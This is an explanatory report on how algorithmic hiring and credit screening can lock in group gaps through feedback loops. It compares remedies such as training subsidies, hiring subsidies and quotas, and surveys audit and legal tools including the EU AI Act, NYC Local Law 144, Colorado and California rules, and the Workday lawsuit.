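A training subsidy raises the number of people who train without lowering the standard they have to meet. In the example market, the gain from training at the low point is 0.32. If a subsidy cuts the cost of training for the middle 40% of the low group from 0.4 to 0.3, those people train, and the qualified share rises from 20% to 60%. The subsidy costs 4 per 100 members of the group, or 6 if everyone who trains receives it. Once employers lower the threshold to 0.4, the gain from training rises to 0.48, which exceeds the full cost of 0.4, and the subsidy can end.

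The subsidy must last until employers have noticed its effect. While they still require 0.8, people who have to pay the full cost gain too little, and the next cohort would fall back to 20%. If only a tenth of applicants are replaced between refits, the subsidy has to last three refits to get the group past the tipping point.

Retraining therefore preserves a gap but also allows a temporary subsidy to close it. If the screener is instead a fixed language model that in effect requires 0.75 from the group, the subsidy still gets 60% of the group to train, but the threshold never changes, so the share drops back to 20% as soon as the payments stop.

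Coate and Loury suggest rewarding workers directly for getting the demanding job, which they consider more reliable than making employers promote workers. A bonus of 0.3 for members of the low group who get that job would raise their gain from training from 0.32 to 0.416. The bonus makes training more attractive at any threshold that trained people pass more often than untrained people.

Liu and colleagues prove that lowering a group's training costs creates an equilibrium with a higher qualification rate, even if no screening rule is accurate. But that equilibrium may be unstable, in which case the group might never settle there. In their simulation based on credit scores, they tested subsidies by varying the Black group's average training cost while keeping it at 0.6 for the other groups. Moderate reductions raised the Black group's final qualification rate, whether the groups shared a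 screening rule or had separate ones.

Large reductions did less well. When the average cost fell below 0.35, the group's final rate went down. With separate rules and an average cost of 0.30, the rate kept cycling. The example market suggests how this can happen. If a subsidy were large enough to get everyone to train, employers would ignore scores and hire everyone, so the next cohort would gain nothing by training.

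Large subsidies for the Black group also reduced the final rates of other groups. Liu and colleagues explain a similar trade-off with a simpler case in which two groups share a rule and one faces much higher costs. Without a subsidy, only the rule that suits the lower-cost group is stable. A subsidy can make the other group's rule stable too, but if the institution settles on it, the lower-cost group trains less than before.

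Policies that improve a disadvantaged group's access to resources may also be slow to work. Fang and Moro cite a model by Levin in which new workers arrive one at a time and unequal treatment can persist for long periods despite such policies.

### Paying employers to hire

A hiring subsidy goes to the employer and so lowers the threshold, which makes its size and timing matter more. In the example market, a payment of 0.25 for each hire from the low group lowers the group's threshold from 0.8 to 0.71. The gain from training rises to 0.42, and 60% train. A payment of 0.5 lowers the threshold to 0.57 and also works at first. But once 60% are qualified, employers who still receive it accept anyone who scores above 0.18. The gain from training then falls to 0.30, and the share who train drops back to 20% in the next cohort. The larger subsidy therefore has to stop as soon as 60% of the group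 are qualified.

In the laboratory markets of Dianat and colleagues, the gap returned after a short subsidy ended. A temporary Italian payroll tax cut for firms that hired women who were out of work had a more lasting effect. Distefano, Incoronato and Raute (2026), in *Female-Targeted Hiring Subsidies, Firm Learning, and Women's Employment*, found that firms persistently hired more women with career breaks, including mothers, after using the subsidy. This fits a false self-confirming belief, because employers who had been unsure about these women could learn from hiring them. It is not evidence that more women trained.

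The Work Opportunity Tax Credit, the main American hiring subsidy, seems to have had no effect. Until it expired in December 2025, it paid employers about 40% of wages, up to $6,000, for new workers from groups such as veterans, people with felony convictions and welfare recipients. *The Limits of Targeted Hiring Subsidies* (Jain, Mommaerts and Weaver, 2026) used administrative records from Wisconsin and found precise estimates showing no effect on hiring, earnings or retention. The Maxwell School's *Does the Work Opportunity Tax Credit Help Workers?* (2026) reports the researchers' estimate that employers would have made 97% of the subsidised hires anyway.

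One reason may be that the person choosing whom to hire often didn't know who qualified. The news site Wisconsin Watch reports that fewer than one in five of 170 companies using the credit asked about eligibility on their application forms. Where they did ask, the human resources office might never pass on the answers. Jain and colleagues found that companies also feared legal trouble if they screened applicants for eligibility.

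*Screening Workers with Affirmative Action* (Huang, 2026) offers another reason why a credit might have little visible effect. In its model, an employer offers workers a choice of contracts, each with an output target and a wage. Workers differ in how costly it is for them to produce, and the employer can't see these differences. Members of the protected group can prove their membership or hide it, but nobody else can claim it.

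If the protected group tends to have higher costs, the employer responds best to the credit by offering the group separate contracts and hiring some members whose costs would otherwise rule them out. If the group tends to have lower costs, the employer offers separate contracts only to the group's most efficient members and treats everyone else alike. Unchanged contracts are therefore consistent with an employer responding optimally to the credit. This can't fully explain the Wisconsin results, which also show no change in hiring.

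Protected workers in Huang's model can always hide their status and take the ordinary contract, so the credit can't make them worse off, as a quota sometimes does. But their costs are fixed from the start, so the credit can change only whom the employer hires and on what terms, not the group's skills. Nothing in the model would therefore keep the groups equal after the credit ended.

### A rule that applies only at entry

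Hu and Chen propose a quota for temporary entry-level jobs only. Firms must fill these jobs in proportion to each group's share of the population, but can hire whomever they like for permanent ones.

To comply, firms set a lower education standard for the group with the worse reputation, whose members pay more for education. Ability has the same distribution in both groups, so hiring the same share of each brings in equally able people. More members of the disadvantaged group then do well at work, which improves the group's reputation and makes education cheaper for the next generation. The two standards converge until firms would meet the quota without having to set different ones. Hu and Chen prove that the only stable outcome is then one in which the groups are equal.

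Firms see exactly how much education each applicant has, which prevents Coate and Loury's patronising equilibrium. Nobody below the standard gets in by luck, so even a low standard is worth meeting. If employers saw only a noisy score, as in the example market, the rule could discourage training.

Hu and Chen also prove that, compared with group-blind hiring or statistical discrimination, the final outcome makes some workers better off and none worse off. This result requires demand for skilled workers to be so strong that adding more doesn't lower their pay. Some members of the favoured group lose entry-level jobs, but in the model they would not have gone on to permanent skilled jobs.

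### Comparing the remedies

The table leaves aside whether the law permits each remedy.

| Remedy | What its designer needs to know | Who bears the cost | Can it end? | Where it can backfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring quota | Group sizes, accuracy of tests, training costs | Employers, and sometimes the favoured group | Only if the low group starts to train | Coate and Loury; Moro and Norman |
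| Equal pay alone | Who does the same work | Firms that hire the cheaper group | No | Mailath and colleagues |
| Required search of both groups | Where firms really look | Firms and the favoured group | Yes | None of these models, but firms may make only a token effort |
| Training subsidy | Training costs, and whether screeners update | Whoever funds it | Yes, once screeners have updated | Liu and colleagues, if it is too large |
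| Hiring subsidy | Who is eligible, and what employers believe | Whoever funds it | Yes, if beliefs or skills have changed | The example market, if it is large and lasts too long |
| Quota at entry only | Each group's share of the population | Favoured applicants for entry-level jobs | Yes | Possibly where education is hard to observe |

The right remedy also depends on whether the employers' low opinion is accurate. Suppose 60% of the low group is already qualified but employers believe that only 20% is. A training subsidy would then go to people who would have trained without it, while a hiring subsidy or deliberate exploration would show employers their mistake. If employers are right that only 20% is qualified, the remedy has to lead more people to train.

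## What audits and laws can detect

An auditor who finds a low impact ratio knows that a group is doing badly, but not why. In three versions of the example market, employers hire 64.8% of one group and 10.4% of the other, a ratio of 0.16, but the cause is different in each.

In the lock-in case, only 20% of the low group trains, because employers expect no more than that. In the copied-bias case, 60% of the group trained before employers adopted a model that imitates a prejudiced manager's old decisions. In the unequal-schooling case, 80% of the group can't train at any realistic cost because local schools don't offer the courses.

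| Low group | Lock-in | Copied bias | Unequal schooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified share | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Score needed | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Hiring rate | 10.4% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Share of hires who are qualified | 69% | 97% | 69% |
| Chance that someone scoring exactly at the threshold is qualified | 50% | 94% | 50% |
| Next cohort's qualified share if every employer requires 0.5 | 60% | 60% | 20% |

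In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues distinguish four possible causes of a gap between groups: the screening rule, the outcome its designers chose to predict, the information they gave it, and real differences between the groups. They argue that the cause is easier to find when software does the screening than when a human manager does, because an investigator can change one fact about an applicant and run the program again. This works only if the law makes firms keep the model and its training data.

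This approach treats a real difference in skill as a cause outside the screening process. In a lock-in, earlier screening produced that difference, so an investigator with full access to the current model could still wrongly attribute it to schooling.

Measuring the ratio twice may not reveal the cause of the gap either. Suppose every employer keeps the copied rule until a new cohort has responded to it. Training is now worth only 0.16, so 20% train, and the hiring rate falls to 4.0%. If employers then refit the rule to this cohort's true skills, the threshold drops to 0.8 and the hiring rate returns to 10.4%. The ratio is 0.16 at the start and at the end, even though the first gap came from a mistaken rule and the second from a real difference in skill.

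### Records that separate the causes

An audit can detect either a copied bias or a false belief by checking what share of the people hired at or just above the threshold are qualified. About half should be, but in the copied-bias case 94% are.

Average performance across all hires is a poor substitute for performance at the hiring threshold. In the lock-in, this average is lower for the low group, so an auditor might conclude that employers are too lenient with that group. Yet someone exactly at the threshold has the same 50% chance in both groups. The measure of performance also has to be fair. The French cashiers did worse under biased managers, so their results partly reflected who supervised them.

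If employers hire nobody from a group, or only people with very high scores, they need to accept some applicants below the threshold to test their beliefs about the group. Suppose an employer that requires a score of 0.8 hires 40 people at random from those in the group who scored between 0.6 and 0.8. About 31 of them will be qualified if 60% of the whole group is, but only about 15 if 20% is. The employer gains about 22 from the trial in the first case and loses about 11 in the second. The trial can correct a false belief, but it can't distinguish a lock-in from unequal schooling, because both leave few applicants qualified.

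An auditor needs to see what happens after the hiring threshold changes to tell unequal schooling from a lock-in. If every employer lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5, the hiring rate in the first cohort rises to 35% in both cases, and only 43% of the new hires are qualified. With unequal schooling, the figures stay at those levels. In a lock-in, 60% of the next cohort trains, the hiring rate rises to 55%, and 82% of hires are qualified. An auditor who stopped after the first cohort would see only a fall in quality.

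Old versions of the model are useful because an auditor can run them on new applicants. In the lock-in, the old threshold would accept 10.4% of the earlier cohort and 23.2% of the later one, while the new threshold accepts 35% and 55%. Comparing the cohorts under the same version shows how much the applicants changed, and comparing the versions on the same cohort shows how much the rule changed.

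Even then, schools might have improved in the same years. A change at most employers in one region but not in another would provide a comparison. A change at a single small employer would be too small for this, because few people would train in response to it.

Applicant numbers matter because the ratio of the groups' hiring rates can improve when people stop applying. Suppose 1,000 members of the low group apply in the lock-in, and employers hire 104. If half of the untrained people stop applying, employers hire only 88, but the group's hiring rate rises to 14.7% and the ratio rises to 0.23. A count of the people who saw the advert would help to show whether missing applicants had lost interest or never heard of the job.

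Results from several employers can show how far a problem extends. If one employer rejects people who do well in similar jobs elsewhere, its screening rule is probably at fault. If only the clients of one vendor reject them, the vendor's shared model is a more likely cause. If hiring rates are low everywhere and each employer's predictions are accurate, the cause could be a lock-in or unequal schooling.

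### A classification of feedback loops

Which records are needed also depends on how the feedback loop works. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) classifies feedback loops in machine-learning systems to explain how they amplify bias over time. In hiring, it helps to sort these loops by what a decision changes.

| What the decision changes | Example | Record that would show it |
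|---|---|---|
| People's skills | Fewer people train because employers expect less | Qualified share of each new cohort |
| Who applies | Rejected people give up | Number of applicants, and of people who saw the advert |
| Applicants' records | A rejection lengthens a gap in someone's CV | The same person's scores over time |
| Performance at work | Cashiers do less under a biased manager | Results by manager as well as by group |
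| The model's data | An employer hires nobody from a group and learns nothing about it | Outcomes of people accepted below the threshold |

A feedback loop requires refitting the model only if the loop runs through the model's data. A model that marks people down for gaps in employment will give a rejected applicant a lower score next year even if the model is never refitted.

### The European rule on feedback loops

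Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act deals specifically with feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after their release. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and must address any such loops with suitable measures. High-risk systems include those that target job adverts, filter applications, evaluate candidates or assess people's creditworthiness.

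The duty doesn't apply to hiring or credit systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, except for those intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. The regulation leaves open whether routine refitting counts as a significant design change. If it doesn't count, a vendor could keep refitting an older hiring model without ever having to comply.

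It is also unclear whether a model "continues to learn" if the vendor refits it once a year and releases a new version. Article 10 partly fills this gap because it applies whether or not a system learns continuously. It requires developers to examine their training data for possible bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs.

The Act also doesn't define "biased". In the lock-in, the model's predictions are accurate, so a developer could argue that there is no biased output to correct. But the Act's preamble warns that bias in historical data can gradually increase and perpetuate existing discrimination. Neither article prescribes a measure, such as the qualified share of each cohort, for deciding whether outputs are biased.

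The 2026 regulation makes testing easier. Its new Article 4a lets developers and users of AI systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. But they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Tracking a lock-in over several cohorts may take longer than the data can be kept, so an auditor would need to keep anonymous totals for each group and version of the system.

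### New York's annual audit

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires audits that measure outcomes at one point in time. An employer may use an automated tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must publish the number of applicants, selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum impact ratio.

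For tools that give scores, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This measure can miss most of a hiring gap. Suppose a tool produces the scores in the example market, employers choose the thresholds, and the two groups are equal in size. In the lock-in, 40% of the low group and 60% of the other group score above the median. The published ratio would be 0.67, while the hiring ratio is 0.16. In the copied-bias case, the two groups have identical scores, so the published ratio would be 1.

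Auditors may also combine data from several employers that use the same tool, which can hide a disparity at one of them.

A researcher could collect the summaries each year and track the ratios and the number of applicants. But the law doesn't require anyone to compare the years, to run old and new versions on the same people, or to report how well hires performed. The summaries therefore can't separate the three causes.

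### Disparate impact in federal law

A practice has a disparate impact if it harms one group more than another, whatever the intention. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has explicitly banned unjustified disparate impact in employment since Congress amended it in 1991. An employer can defend a practice by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Applicants can still win if the employer has refused to adopt an effective alternative that does less harm.

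Federal agencies have largely stopped bringing disparate impact cases. An executive order in April 2025 directed them to give these cases the lowest priority. The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026 and the employment commission's plan to rescind its guidelines followed. None of this repeals the statute, and applicants can still sue, but they have to find the evidence themselves.

Disparate impact claims have a weaker legal basis in lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't explicitly mention disparate impact, and lenders' liability has rested mainly on a federal regulation and its official commentary. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes that regulation, moved in November 2025 to remove disparate impact from it. Mortgages are also covered by the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 allows disparate impact claims. Borrowers therefore have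 a firmer legal basis for challenging a mortgage model than a model for credit cards or car loans.

A court in such a case usually examines the effects of a practice over the period in dispute. Evidence from earlier versions may help to explain a gap, but the legal test doesn't require either side to show whether the gap grew. An employer in a lock-in could defend its model by showing that its predictions were accurate. Applicants could reply that a different rule would lead more people to train, but that benefit would come later and depend on what other employers did.

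### Colorado and California

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 but never enforced it. The law would have required users of AI systems to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). A federal court blocked enforcement in April 2026 while a lawsuit continued, and the governor signed a replacement in May.

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies from 1 January 2027. It covers software that materially influences decisions in areas such as employment and lending. A company that uses such software must tell people beforehand. Within 30 days of a rejection, it must explain what part the software played and how to find out more about it, including its version number. Rejected applicants can ask for a human review, which the company must offer as far as is commercially reasonable.

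Colorado's law requires developers to tell their clients about updates likely to affect the results, and to keep version numbers and change logs for at least three years. An investigator could use these records to work out when a model changed, but not whether a gap had grown, because the law doesn't require a bias audit, selection rates by group or data on how hires performed. The law also excludes advertising and search, so it might not cover a system that never shows a job to one group. The EU's list does include targeted job adverts.

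Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties. The attorney general's office said it would focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce about the October 2026 draft rules, Crenshaw (2026) objected that this policy isn't binding and gives businesses nothing definite to plan around. A lock-in involves no intent, so it would be an unlikely early target.

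California's privacy rules on automated decisions start on the same day. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they apply only when software makes a significant decision without human involvement, while Colorado's rules apply when software has a real influence on the decision. Californians can ask how a business used the software's output and how it will use it in future decisions. The answer could show an applicant that an old score still counts against them, but it wouldn't provide figures for a group.

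| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Does it cover change over time? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Applies to hiring and credit from December 2027 | Yes, but with no set measure |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | In force | No, it requires a new snapshot each year |
| Title VII | In force, mostly through private lawsuits | Only as evidence about a disputed practice |
| Federal lending law | Firmer for mortgages than for other credit | Only as evidence about a disputed practice |
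| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Applies from January 2027 | Changes in the software, but not in groups' results |
| California's privacy rules | Apply from January 2027 | Future use of one person's result, but not groups' results |

### Mobley v. Workday

Lawsuits may produce better records than audits, especially if applicants can sue the screening vendor, which may hold results from many employers. A suit against a single employer normally produces evidence only about that employer.

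Derek Mobley's 2023 lawsuit against Workday has become the leading test of a vendor's liability. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin let it go ahead on the theory that Workday acts as an agent of the employers whose applicants it screens. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that on 22 June 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that California's discrimination law didn't cover its screening of people outside the state for jobs elsewhere. She held that the company could be liable because it had allegedly taken part in unlawful conduct from its California headquarters.

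Lin also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment. Each rejection can lengthen such a gap, so this claim concerns one of the loops classified above. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Claims about Black applicants, women and people over 40 remain.

The ruling allows the claims to proceed but does not decide whether the software discriminated. Workday says that the allegations are false, that its software considers only qualifications, and that it doesn't make hiring decisions.

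Colorado's new law also exposes developers to liability. In a case under the state's discrimination laws, a court must divide fault between the developer and the employer. The developer is liable only if the software materially influenced the decision and the employer used it as intended. Neither company can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other.

### Separate thresholds and quotas

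American law prohibits some of the remedies in the economists' models. Since 1991, Title VII has barred employers from adjusting scores or using "different cutoff scores" on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer who required a score of 0.8 from one racial group and 0.4 from another would break this rule, and so would one who lowered a group's threshold to meet a quota. Courts have not settled whether every software score counts as a test, but treating applicants differently by race or sex is generally unlawful anyway.

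Two Supreme Court decisions, from 1979 and 1987, allow employers to adopt limited, temporary plans to correct imbalances in jobs that had long excluded a group. They don't support a fixed quota with no end date, and the Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious college admissions has added to doubts about how long the two decisions will survive. Lenders can't use separate thresholds by race or sex in ordinary lending.

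European law gives employers slightly more freedom. The EU's Court of Justice has allowed them to prefer a woman over an equally qualified man where women are under-represented, if they also consider each candidate's circumstances. In 2000, it rejected a Swedish rule that gave posts to less qualified candidates from the under-represented sex. A lower threshold for one group could have the same effect, so it would be hard to defend.

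A ban on separate thresholds can end a lock-in, as the common threshold of 0.6 did for two groups of equal size in the example market. But in the first year under that threshold, employers hire 25.6% of the low group and 44.8% of the other, a ratio of 0.57. An audit of that year's hiring alone would flag the policy, even though it goes on to close the gap.

The ban does harm where the same information means different things in different groups. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of teachers whose recommendation letters underrate students of one race. Only a model that uses race can detect this bias and correct for it. Kleinberg and colleagues note that it isn't entirely clear whether the law allows this.

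Some remedies don't require different standards for different groups. Employers can generally advertise more widely, and governments can subsidise training for everyone who faces high costs, whatever their group. An employer can also favour applicants about whom it has little data. The exploring model of Li and colleagues could do this without using race, ethnicity or sex.
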